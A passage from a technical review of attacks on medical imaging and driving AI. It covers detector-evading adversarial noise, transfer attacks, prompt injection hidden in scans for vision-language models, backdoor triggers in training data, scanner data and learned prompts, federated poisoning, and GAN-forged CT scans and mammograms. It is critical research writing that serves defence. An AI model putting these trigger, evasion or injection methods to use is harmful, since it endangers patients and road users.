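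total loss = classification loss + Σₗ (λₗ/2) dₗ²

Here dₗ is the distance between the image's features in layer l and the centre of the nearest normal cluster, relative to the cluster's spread, and λₗ is that layer's weight. Minimising the total produces an image that the model misdiagnoses but whose features look ordinary.

On chest X-rays, with a budget of 1/256, this adaptive attack cut the area under the curve from 1.00 to 0.73 for a detector based on the density of normal features, to 0.32 for a small neural network, and to 0.00 for a detector that measured distance from the normal clusters. The last result means that every altered image scored as more normal than every clean one. A defender who knew this could flag images unusually close to the normal clusters, though an attacker could respond by aiming for a more average distance.

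The attack worked less well when the attacker knew the network's architecture but not its parameters. In that test, on retinal images with a budget of 4/256, hiding the features reduced the share of successful attacks on ResNet-50 from 83% to 68%, but still cut the distance-based detector's score from 1.00 to 0.09. The near-perfect detection that Ma and colleagues reported therefore applies to attackers who do not know they face a detector.

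### What makes an attack transfer

An outside attacker would usually have to build the attack on a substitute model. In the black-box tests by Finlayson and colleagues, the substitute had the same architecture, pretraining and data source as the target, which is close to the best case for an attacker. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) varied these conditions one at a time. The study used about 89,000 retinal photographs, 112,000 chest X-rays and 328,000 small images of lymph node tissue, with two convolutional architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. The attacker could not query the target. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, and each could change by at most 0.02, or about two and a half brightness steps.

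The table gives the target's area under the curve, averaged over FGSM and PGD, for models trained without pretraining. "Other data" means a separate half of the same collection, with no patients in common.

| Attacker's substitute model | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, other data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
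| Different architecture, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, other data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Every mismatch weakened the attack, even though the "other data" came from the same source. A real outsider might have only scans from another hospital, taken on different machines, which would probably weaken the attack further.

Pretraining had the opposite effect in two of the three tasks. When both models were pretrained on ImageNet and shared an architecture, the attack reduced the retinal model's score from 0.94 to 0.00 and the chest X-ray model's from 0.78 to 0.31. Even with different architectures, the retinal score fell to 0.24, compared with 0.55 when neither model was pretrained. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pretrained models keep some of what they learned from ImageNet and so draw similar boundaries between classes. In the lymph node task, where pretraining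 had not improved accuracy, attacks between pretrained models transferred less well. This result fits their explanation, but three tasks are too few to establish it.

Keeping the training data private did little to protect a pretrained retinal model. The team trained the model on about 3,900 images and attacked it using a substitute model trained on about 39,000 other images. The target's score fell from 0.88 to 0.13. A model trained on the same small set without pretraining barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.60, but few hospitals would want a model that scores so low. Developers who skip pretraining to resist attacks may therefore lose much of the model's accuracy.

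Bortsova and colleagues dispute the claim that medical systems are easy to attack. In their black-box tests, the changes to the images became visible before the attacks reached full strength. But the first authors judged visibility themselves, on a sample of images, and they suggest a blinded study with medical experts.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Most of these experiments attacked convolutional networks, but many newer medical models are transformers. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) compared the two on tumour slides in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*. The two types were about equally accurate on clean images, but the transformers were far more robust to white-box and black-box attacks. The team therefore recommended transformers for pathology systems.

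Later results suggest that the advantage is limited. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, tested a small transformer that detects malaria in blood cells. They rounded its parameters to 8-bit integers so it would fit on a portable microscope. It was 97.9% accurate on clean images and resisted single-step attacks, but PGD cut its accuracy to 0%, as it did for MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network. Against a transfer attack, which is computed on a substitute model, the transformer kept 81% accuracy. Testing only single-step and transfer attacks could therefore have made it seem safe.

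An attack built on one transformer can also work against another. Wang and colleagues, for example, transferred a noise pattern from UNI2-h to Virchow2. Both are large foundation models, and many developers build their own classifiers on the same foundation model. An attacker who obtains that shared model can therefore compute gradients through most of the system without having seen a particular hospital's classifier.

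### Attacks on outlines and locations

A segmentation network labels every pixel, so the attacker raises the loss summed over many pixels instead of the loss on one label. Changing the labels of a few pixels usually does no harm. To affect treatment, the attack would have to erase a tumour from the segmentation, add one, or move its edge far enough to alter the measured size. Attack success rate is therefore a poor measure. A fall in the Dice score is more informative, though it does not distinguish a slightly ragged edge from a small missed tumour.

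There is less evidence on segmentation than on classification. *Generalizability vs. Robustness* (2018) used adversarial examples to compare medical networks on both tasks. Ma and colleagues report that performance dropped marginally, by amounts that varied between models, though the changes to the images were small. In *How Resilient Are Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis?*, Maliamanis, Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022) attacked classification and segmentation models without access to the models' internals. Their method removes selected information from an image instead of adding noise.

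Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, attacked a U-Net that stands in for human readers when a hospital compares scanner settings to find the lowest radiation dose that still gives a usable image. The U-Net looked for cylinders 3 to 7 millimetres wide in scans of a plastic test object. It marked the cylinder's position and gave a confidence score from 0 to 3, as human readers had done. Errors in its output could lead a hospital to choose too high or too low a dose for many patients.

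A single-step white-box attack changed the confidence score in up to 75% of cases while the images still looked normal. The marked position was harder to disturb, with success rates of about 25% for small changes and 42% for moderate ones. Balli and colleagues think the U-Net's spatial structure may explain the difference. But success is also defined differently for the two tasks. Any change in score counts, even a move from "certainly present" to the next grade down, whereas a small shift in position does not.

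Balli and colleagues also used a slower attack that searches repeatedly for the smallest effective change, and it succeeded only 52% of the time on the score and 55% on the position. Carlini and colleagues (2019), in guidelines summarised by Bortsova and colleagues, recommend checking that multi-step white-box attacks do better than single-step ones. If they do not, the attack may be badly set up. The slower attack was designed for networks with a separate output for each class, but the observer produces one continuous number, which the team then divided into four grades. A better-adapted attack could therefore probably succeed more than 52% of the time.

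### Instructions hidden in the image

Vision-language models can read text in images, which allows a simpler attack called prompt injection. The attacker writes an instruction into the scan, in letters too small or too faint for a person to notice, and the model may follow it as if the user had typed it. This requires no gradients, no substitute model and almost no technical skill.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) reports 594 attacks on four general-purpose models: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. Text hidden in several kinds of medical image could make all four give harmful answers. The models date from 2024 and have since been replaced by much more capable ones, so the success rates are weak evidence about current products.

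The problem extends beyond those four models because vision-language models receive the doctor's question and the contents of the image through the same channel, so they can treat text in a scan as an instruction. A classifier trained only to separate pneumonia from healthy lungs does not process instructions at all. Deleting all text from scans would also remove the legitimate markings that X-rays often carry, such as a letter showing which side of the body is which.

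### From the network's input to a hospital file

In nearly all the noise experiments, the researchers changed the pixel values just before the image entered the network. Bortsova and colleagues state that they assume an attacker can do this. In a hospital, the attacker would more likely alter a stored file, and software would then crop, shrink and rescale the image before the model received it.

File formats matter because the most striking results involve extremely small changes. An 8-bit image stores only whole brightness steps, so if an attacker saved the half-step changes from the tests by Ma and colleagues as an 8-bit image of the same size, rounding would erase nearly all of them. An attacker can still produce half-step changes if software later shrinks the image by averaging pixels. For example, if the software reduces an X-ray from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 256 by 256 by averaging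 blocks of 16 pixels, raising eight pixels in a block by one step raises the average by exactly half a step. The attacker must know how the software shrinks the image, since a different method or a shifted crop would disturb the pattern.

CT scans store thousands of brightness levels, and software usually selects the range that suits the organ before passing the image to the model. Any change outside that range disappears. But the finer levels let an attacker make smaller changes than an 8-bit image could hold.

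Medical images are in one respect easier to attack than road scenes. As Finlayson and colleagues point out, the images are taken with standard positioning and exposure, so an attack does not have to keep working as the light and angle change.

Each lymph node image that Bortsova and colleagues used measures 96 by 96 pixels, while a full pathology slide often has more than a billion pixels (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*). Most systems therefore divide a slide into patches and combine the results. Fooling the model on one patch may not change the diagnosis for the slide, and an experiment on single patches cannot show how many patches an attacker would have to alter to change it.

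Gradient access is the most favourable assumption for the attacker. It is realistic for an insider at the developer, or when the developer has published the model, but not for someone who has only broken into a hospital's image store. The transfer results are a better guide to what that attacker could achieve, and they range from complete failure of the target model to almost no effect.

### Worst-case and ordinary disturbance

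An adversarial test asks whether any change within the budget can make the model fail. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, ask instead how often it fails under random disturbance. For an image x with the correct label y, they define probabilistic robustness as

R(x) = P(f(x + δ) = y)

where f is the model and δ is a disturbance drawn at random from a chosen kind, such as blur. If one disturbance in a million changed the answer, the model would fail a worst-case test but have a probabilistic robustness of 99.9999%.

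The team tested two ResNets on PathMNIST, a set of colorectal tissue images, and ran no adversarial attacks. ResNet-18 was 90.7% accurate on clean images but only 66% accurate when the images were out of focus and 40% under motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but scored about the same under motion blur (41%). Poor microscope focus is far more common than an attack, though these figures may exaggerate the effect of blur on real slides, because PathMNIST images measure only 28 by 28 pixels and a slight blur removes much of the detail.

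A model that performs well under ordinary disturbance can still be vulnerable to an attacker. Bortsova and colleagues shuffled the noise from their FGSM attack on retinal images, moving each pixel change to a random place without altering its size. The shuffled noise lowered the model's area under the curve from 0.86 to 0.85, while the original noise lowered it to 0.44.

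## Experiments that poison training data or models

Evasion experiments alter only the input to a trained model. In a poisoning experiment, researchers alter part of the training data, train a model on it and then run two tests. The first uses ordinary images, to see whether a hospital or carmaker would notice anything wrong. The second uses images that carry the trigger. Because the researchers both poison the data and train the model, their results can show that a model learns a backdoor, but not how easily an outsider could get poisoned images into a real training set.

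### A backdoor made of pen marks

Doctors sometimes draw on the skin next to a mole before photographing it. In *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026) used these marks as a trigger. They selected 335 images with pen marks from ISIC, a public collection of skin photographs. Of these, 294 showed benign lesions and 41 showed malignant ones. They labelled all 335 as malignant, which meant changing 294 labels. They did not alter the images, because the trigger was already in them.

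Next they built a dataset with 3,350 images in each class, so that marked images made up 10% of the malignant class and 5% of the dataset. They trained a ResNet-50 on 70% of the images, used 20% to pick the best version of the model and kept 10% for the final test. The model was 95% accurate across all test images, marked and unmarked. It classified marked lesions as malignant 96% of the time.

These figures are less precise than they look. If the marked images were spread evenly, only about 34 were in the test set, so each counts for three percentage points, and about four of those lesions really were malignant. The team also trained no comparison model on the correct labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much the backdoor reduced accuracy.

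Pen marks could mislead a model even without an attack. Under the correct labels, 88% of the marked lesions were benign, so a model could learn to associate pen marks with benign lesions. A backdoor of this kind works like ordinary dataset bias, except that an attacker chooses the direction of the bias.

Nikulins and colleagues also tried an invisible trigger on brain MRI slices, a tiny brightening of the black background. After they poisoned 10% of the data, the model reported a tumour in all 150 triggered test images. Two other architectures gave the same result. However, the team had left out normalisation, a common step that rescales each image's brightness and can erase the trigger by turning the background black again.

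### Patches, frequencies and raw scanner data

A visible patch is the simplest trigger to add, but a doctor may notice it. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, hid the trigger in an image's frequencies instead. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes its position. The FIBA attack takes an unrelated picture and mixes some of its amplitude into the coarse waves of the medical image:

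A′ = (1 − α)A + αAₜ

Here A is the amplitude of the medical image, Aₜ is that of the unrelated picture, and α is the share mixed in. The phase stays the same, so organs and edges stay in place and only the broad shading changes slightly.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System*, placed the trigger even earlier, in the scanner's raw measurements. A CT scanner measures how much X-ray radiation passes through the body from many angles, and software reconstructs a picture from these measurements. A patch added to the raw measurements spreads across the picture as visible damage, so the team used gradients to find which measurements affected the picture and which affected the diagnosis, and shaped the trigger accordingly.

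The table compares the two attacks with a plain patch on the same data. The skin photographs fall into eight classes, and the CT images show patients with and without COVID-19.

| Trigger | Images | Poisoning rate | Accuracy of unpoisoned model | Clean accuracy of poisoned model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | Skin photographs | 10% | 86.2% | 86.1% | 99.9% |
| Frequency change (FIBA) | Skin photographs | 10% | 86.2% | 85.4% | 99.5% |
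| Patch in raw CT data | Lung CT | Not stated | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98.1% |
| Shaped trigger in raw CT data | Lung CT | Not stated | 99.8% | 99.2% | 98.4% |

All four triggers worked almost every time and reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. They differed mainly in how easily a person would spot them. In the CT experiment, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how closely an altered image matches the original, was 42 decibels for the shaped trigger and only 16 for the patch. At a tenth of the chosen strength, the shaped trigger succeeded only 2.7% of the time.

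The CT result has two weaknesses besides the missing poisoning rate. Yang and colleagues divided the data at random by image, not by patient, so neighbouring slices from one person could end up in both the training and test sets. That may explain why the unpoisoned model was 99.8% accurate. They also write that an attacker needs access only to the scanner, but this is true only after someone has trained the model on poisoned data.

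Backdoors were much less reliable when the model had to outline or locate something. Feng, Ma and colleagues poisoned 30% of a set of kidney CT scans so that the trigger would make the model label tumour as healthy kidney. FIBA caused 71% of tumour pixels to be mislabelled this way, and the white patch 59%. WaNet, which bends the image slightly, reached only 22%, although it had succeeded 99% of the time on skin photographs. The team attributes the lower rates to the way patches and bending disturb the pixels whose labels the model has to learn.

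Even these rates are probably too high. The WaNet trigger reduced the overlap between the predicted and real tumour (the shared area divided by the total area of both regions) only from 53% to 50%. Most of WaNet's 22% is therefore likely to be tumour that the model would have mistaken for kidney anyway, and the other methods' rates must include similar errors. FIBA's trigger did have a large effect, cutting the overlap from 55% to 21%. In a third task, the trigger was meant to make a detector mistake flaws in endoscopy images for surgical instruments. No method succeeded more than 17% of the time, even with 20% of the training data poisoned.

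A backdoor may also respond to more than its intended trigger. In an early version of FIBA, mixing in other pictures set off the backdoor 83% of the time. Training the model to ignore 1,000 decoy pictures cut the rate to 7%. Ordinary medical images can cause the same problem, because endoscopy and ultrasound images often contain dark borders, coloured patches and text that resemble common triggers (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *StealthMark*).

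### Backdoors in a learned prompt

A medical foundation model trained on images and captions can classify a scan by comparing it with a short description of each possible diagnosis. It turns the scan and the descriptions into lists of numbers and picks the description that matches best. The wording of the descriptions affects the result, so developers often replace the handwritten text around each diagnosis name with a learned prompt, a small set of numbers tuned on a few labelled images and placed before the name. The model stays frozen, meaning its parameters don't change.

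Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) showed in *BAPLe* that a prompt can carry a backdoor by itself. They tuned the prompt and a faint noise pattern together until ordinary scans matched the right diagnosis and scans with the noise and a small patch matched the one the attacker chose. They limited the noise to 8/255. The method needed only 32 training images per class, and the number of parameters it adjusted was about 0.1% of the number in the model.

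The team tested two models on three collections of chest X-rays, and the attack succeeded on 96.5% to 100% of images with the trigger. Accuracy on images without the trigger usually stayed within two percentage points of an unpoisoned prompt's or exceeded it. The exception was the MedCLIP model on one collection, where accuracy fell from 58.5% to 47.2%, which a hospital could notice in a routine check.

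Simpler triggers gave much less consistent results with learned prompts. Across all the models and datasets, a plain patch had success rates between 15% and 100%. The 15% is an average over all nine possible targets in a dataset of nine tissue types. It is close to complete failure, since a trigger with no effect would score 11% if the count included images that already belonged to the target class, as the paper's definition implies. *BAPLe++*, a follow-up paper, excluded those images when it repeated the full attack on four models, and still found success rates of 82% to 100%.

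*BAPLe++* also tested what happens when a hospital downloads an infected prompt and uses it with a different model, with both the prompt and its trigger left unchanged. The success rate of attacks built on MedCLIP fell by less than ten percentage points on BioMedCLIP, another X-ray model, but attacks transferred from BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP became considerably weaker. Between two pathology models, the result depended on the dataset. On images of digestive tissue, the attack remained almost as strong, but clean accuracy dropped substantially. That would make the threat less serious in practice, since a hospital has little reason to keep a prompt that works badly on ordinary images.

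The proposed defence, called DePLe, trains a new prompt on a small set of clean, labelled images and pushes it away from the suspect one. It minimises

classification loss − distance from the suspect prompt

where the distance is between the lists of numbers that the two prompts produce for each diagnosis. *BAPLe++* compared DePLe with four simple ways of filtering the image, such as blurring and JPEG compression, on 12 combinations of model and dataset. DePLe gave the lowest attack success in nine of them, usually with little or no loss of clean accuracy. In the best case, success fell from 99.6% to 5.1%. But in half of the combinations it stayed above 40%, and in the worst it was still 67%, so DePLe weakens the backdoor more often than it removes it.

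A hospital with clean, labelled images could replace the suspect prompt with a new one trained in the usual way, but the defence tables don't give the attack's success against such a prompt. Without that figure, no one can say how much of the protection comes from pushing away from the infected prompt and how much from starting again. The researchers trained such prompts only to study clean accuracy, which was lower than with DePLe in several settings. They also left attackers who know about DePLe to future work.

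### One malicious hospital

Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model without pooling their scans. Each hospital trains a copy on its own scans and sends the changes in its parameters to a server, which averages them and sends back the updated model. This improves privacy, but it also prevents anyone outside a hospital from inspecting its scans for triggers.

Averaging gives some protection against a dishonest member. If 50 hospitals of equal size take part, averaging divides the malicious hospital's contribution by 50 in each round. However, that hospital can submit changes in the same direction every round, and the others have no triggered images with which to train the backdoor out of the model. It could also enlarge its changes to offset the averaging, unless the server limits their size.

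The experimental evidence covers only parts of this scenario. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a test by Shen and colleagues in which many users contributed data features to a central classifier. An attacker who poisoned 10% of the training data made the model misclassify a target class 99% of the time. This attack had no trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably have exposed it. In medicine, Yang and colleagues cite work by Jin and Li (2023) on federated networks that generate synthetic medical images. Poisoning these networks led to poor-quality images, which sabotages a research tool but doesn't cause a false diagnosis of the attacker's choosing.

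*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical scenario in which one hospital makes a shared pathology model miss rare cancers everywhere it is used. The paper calculates that 250 poisoned samples from one of 50 hospitals would be only 0.025% of the combined data. The calculation assumes that each hospital contributes 20,000 samples, so the poisoned samples would be 1.25% of that hospital's own data, and a local audit would be much more likely to find them.

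### Backdoors in driving systems

Road signs were among the earliest targets. Gu and colleagues trained a classifier to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign had a small sticker on it, such as a yellow sticky note. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. They then retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, as a developer might do with a downloaded model. The trigger still lowered accuracy by an average of 25%, so retraining had not removed the backdoor.

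The researchers pasted most of these triggers into image files, but they also photographed a real stop sign with a note stuck to it, and the network misread that too. A pasted trigger has the same colours and sharp edges in every file, whereas a real one looks different as distance, light and angle change, so a model that responds to the pasted version may miss it. One photograph of one sign suggests that a physical trigger can work, but it doesn't give a success rate.

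In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2022) used traffic cones as the trigger. One version of the attack changed the lane markings recorded in the training labels. The other left the labels correct and hid the manipulation so that it appeared only after the software shrank the image, which makes it much harder to find by checking the data. They tested the attack on public datasets and physical vehicles, which is stronger evidence than tests using only triggers pasted into images.

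LiDAR triggers must work as shapes, because a point cloud records distance and not colour. *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022) poisoned a small number of point clouds so that the detector would miss a vehicle when a common object was present. Since LiDAR points are sparse, a trigger must be fairly large to show up reliably. *BadFusion* (2024) avoids this problem in systems that combine LiDAR with cameras by putting a small trigger in the camera image alone. Fusion moves the camera's information into a 3D map of the scene, which can break the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen output. BadFusion preserves that link, and it succeeded more often than earlier camera-based backdoors. A second sensor therefore does not automatically protect a car when an attacker has poisoned the joint training.

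A backdoor in a vision-language model can change a driving decision, not only a label. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a model to recommend sudden acceleration when the image showed a pedestrian holding a red balloon, and it did so 92% of the time. This rate measures the model's recommendations, not the movements of a car, which might have other safeguards. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) used faint reflections in the image to delay the model by making it produce very long answers, and this delay can be as dangerous as a wrong decision.

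These success rates are hard to compare. *Meta-Research on Backdoors* (2026) reviewed 16 papers on models that combine images and text and found that 14 used their own datasets and that the papers defined attack success differently. Comparison will get harder as driving systems take on more tasks. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists backdoors that distort what a machine perceives, bias its plans or trigger harmful actions, and each kind needs its own measure of success.

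### Do a few hundred poisoned images always suffice?

Abtahi and colleagues claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare model regardless of the size of its training set, typically with success rates of at least 60%. Their best-known example, 250 poisoned images in a training set of a million, is hypothetical, so the evidence for the claim has to come from the studies they cite.

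The strongest of these studies concerns language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (pieces of text). The number of poisoned documents an attacker needed stayed nearly constant, although the amount of training text grew more than fortyfold. They saw the same pattern when they poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, a later stage of training. This is good evidence for the claim in language models, but none of the models were trained on medical images. Two other studies cited for the claim also concern language models, one on training them to follow instructions and one on training them with human feedback.

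The evidence that Abtahi and colleagues cite for images is much weaker, and neither source can support the figure attached to it. They write that poisoning a convolutional network takes about 200 to 400 samples whether it trains on 10,000 images or a million, citing a 2019 version of *BadNets*. The experiments in the 2017 version use handwritten digits and traffic signs, not medical images, and the datasets are far smaller than a million images. For their vision transformer figure, they cite a 2018 paper on "trojaning" neural networks, which appeared about two years before the vision transformer.

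In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested poisoning attacks on everyday photographs. They found that success can depend strongly on the size of the dataset even when the poisoned percentage stays the same. At a fixed percentage, a larger dataset also contains more poisoned images, so this result doesn't show that the number of poisoned images alone determines success.

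*Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) has the same limitation. It compared training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 images with equal percentages of poison. Simple label flipping always did more damage in larger sets, as expected if the number of poisoned images matters. But the paper's own attack worked best with 500 images in some tests, so the pattern is not consistent.

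None of these imaging experiments tested the claim directly by adding clean images while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed. The closest evidence is a rough comparison between two sets of results in *BAPLe*, both on colorectal tissue. With 108 training images, about five of them poisoned if the team used its standard 5% rate, the attack succeeded 94% of the time. With 288 images and a 2% rate, or about six poisoned images, it succeeded 72% of the time. More clean data seems to have weakened the attack, contrary to the claim, but with so few poisoned images, chance could account for much of the difference.

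An attack may succeed with fewer than 100 poisoned images or fail with more than 500. Hanif and colleagues report success above 90% with only eight poisoned images out of 288. (They call this a rate of 5%, but it is 2.8%.) One attack tested by Schwarzschild and colleagues used 800 poisoned images and succeeded 69% of the time on an older network, but as little as 18% on ResNet-18. Randomly flipping and cropping the training images cut the success rate of another attack from 88% to 19%. Most developers routinely use such steps, so an attack that works in a simplified experiment may fail in a real training run.

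One plausible argument for the claim is that clean images don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to make the model unlearn it. Abtahi and colleagues add that with three to five passes through the data, a model processes 250 poisoned samples a total of 750 to 1,250 times, regardless of how many clean samples there are. But this holds only if the number of passes stays the same. Suppose a developer instead stops training after the model has processed a million images, counting repeats. If the training set has 10,000 images, the model goes through it 100 times and processes the 250 poisoned images a total of 25,000 times. If the set has a million images, the model processes each poisoned image once. The training schedule can therefore determine whether the count or the proportion of poisoned images matters.

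Poisoning 250 images might be enough to corrupt a medical imaging model trained on a million, but there is no good evidence that it is. The language-model results are still a serious reason for hospitals not to assume that a large dataset protects them.

### Who could plant a backdoor

A company that trains the model has the most control, because it can choose the images, the labels and the training method. It could also use one of the provably undetectable backdoors. Hanif and colleagues describe a hospital that sends a few labelled scans to an outside provider and gets back a tailored prompt. Anyone who publishes model weights or prompts for download has nearly the same opportunity, and could reach many hospitals at once.

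A labelling firm has less control, but the pen-mark experiment shows that it may not need more. Its staff could mislabel only the images that already contain a particular feature, such as pen marks on skin or cones on a road, and would not have to alter any image. A buyer who rechecks a random sample of labels might find a few errors but take them for carelessness, unless someone notices that the mislabelled images all share that feature.

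Abtahi and colleagues name radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators as hospital insiders. But access to images is often not enough. A technician who adds a trigger to a scan may not control its label, which might come from the radiologist's report. A data analyst who assembles both scans and labels is better placed to poison the data.

Attackers without inside access can poison training data through public datasets. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that some collections of everyday images contain millions of files from unknown sources, too many to check by hand. A poisoned file in a popular collection could reach every developer who uses that collection, but the attacker can't know how each will train their model, which strongly affects whether the model learns the backdoor.

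Each of these attackers must also present the trigger once the model is in use. Changing raw CT data requires access to the scanner or its network connection, whereas anyone can draw on skin or carry a balloon. Triggers that are easier to present are also likely to occur by chance more often, so someone may notice sooner that the model makes errors when they appear.

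## Studies with radiologists and hospital networks

Before an altered scan can harm a patient, it often has to get past a radiologist as well as a model. How hard that is depends on the kind of change. A perturbed image contains faint noise computed to mislead a model, but its anatomy looks unchanged to a person. A forged image shows different anatomy, such as a tumour that the patient doesn't have. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, argue that a radiologist may easily catch a perturbed image because the model's output won't match what the radiologist sees. With a forgery, both the radiologist and the model detect the false tumour, so their readings agree. Making the model resistant to noise would not help, because the model is correctly identifying what the forged image shows.

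### Tumours added to and removed from CT scans

Mirsky and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to add evidence of lung cancer to scans and to remove it. A GAN trains two networks against each other, one to produce fake images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. The team's software, CT-GAN, cuts a small cube out of a scan, blanks its centre and fills the gap with tissue that matches the surroundings. The team trained one version on tumours at least 10 millimetres wide, so it fills the gap with a tumour. They trained the other on harmless spots under 3 millimetres, so it replaces a tumour with healthy-looking tissue.

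Three radiologists with two to seven years of experience diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing that any were forged. The team had added tumours to 30 scans, removed them from another 30 and left 20 untouched. According to the paper's summary, the radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and found no cancer in 94% of those with removed tumours. The detailed results support the first figure (89 of 90 readings) but give 81 of 90, or 90%, for the second. The radiologists made one mistake in 60 readings of untouched scans, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors. They also judged that a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

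The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. Added tumours still fooled them 60% of the time, and removed tumours did so 87% of the time. There were only 15 readings of each kind, so one different answer would have changed either rate by almost seven percentage points. The paper also gives averages of 70% and 90%, which seem to include the AI model as a fourth reader that was always fooled. The warning may have helped more with added tumours because they give a suspicious reader something to examine, whereas a removal leaves only ordinary-looking tissue.

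One of the radiologists examined 20 scans, half of them forged by a cruder method: pasting in a real tumour from another patient. The radiologist identified all ten forgeries but also called three of the ten genuine scans fake. The pasted tumours had mismatched noise and cut across airways, flaws that CT-GAN avoids by taking the surrounding tissue into account.

CT-GAN also fooled a lung cancer screening model that won a million-dollar competition in 2017. The model found cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours. The paper's text gives the model's error rate on forged scans as 100%, but the detailed results show that it still detected cancer in four of the 30 scans with tumours removed.

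Newer models may respond differently when lesions are removed. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) digitally erased lesions to test whether models base their answers on the image. The study was not about attacks, but its edits resemble those an attacker might make. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist could barely tell edited images from unedited ones, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.64 and 0.68. But the edits did not always change the diagnosis. The two doctors still reported the lesion in 16 of the 36 images edited with the main tool, perhaps because the tool had left some signs of disease.

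In the 20 images where the specialists no longer reported the lesion, nine commercial vision-language models still reported it 43% of the time on average. Such models might resist a removal attack, but partly because they produce false positives. They also reported findings in 9% to 31% of unedited images without lesions. These results are interim, and more radiologists are reading the images.

### Forged mammograms

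Zhou, Zuley and their team worked with 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had cancer confirmed by biopsy. They trained a model to detect cancer and used GANs to make cancerous mammograms look healthy and healthy ones look cancerous. They then counted how often a forgery reversed a correct answer.

| Forgery | Correct on the real image | Wrong on the forged image |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer removed | 44 of 74 | 42 of 44 (95.5%) |
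| Cancer inserted | 319 of 364 | 209 of 319 (65.5%) |
| Both | 363 of 438 | 251 of 363 (69.1%) |

The combined rate is close to the rate for insertions because most of the test images were healthy. Removals may have worked more often because the model already tended to classify images as healthy, having missed 30 of the 74 real cancers.

Five breast-imaging specialists then tried to spot the forgeries. They labelled each image real, not real or unsure, and did not have to diagnose anything. In the first mixed test, half of the 436 images were forged, and the readers caught between 29% and 71% of the forgeries. The team trained them on 100 examples, each with a real image, its forged counterpart and the difference between the two, but no explanation. The readers then judged 440 new images, half of them forged.

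| Reader (years of experience) | Forgeries caught before training | After | Real images recognised before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Only Reader 3 clearly improved after training, although Zhou and colleagues consider the approach promising. Reader 2 caught more forgeries but doubted even more real images, becoming more suspicious without getting better at telling the two apart. After training, Reader 5 called a larger share of real images fake than of forged ones. No group took the second test without training, so practice or the change of images could explain some of the differences.

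The readers viewed mammograms reduced to 1,728 by 1,408 pixels from originals of up to 4,096 by 3,328. They might have spotted more flaws at full size, although a forger with a better generator could also have produced more convincing detail.

### Fakes from general-purpose image generators

The forgers in these two studies had to train their own networks on medical images. Today, anyone can ask a commercial image generator in plain language for a fake X-ray. Tordjman, Yuce and colleagues tested such images on 17 radiologists from six countries, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, which also published the study in one of its journals.

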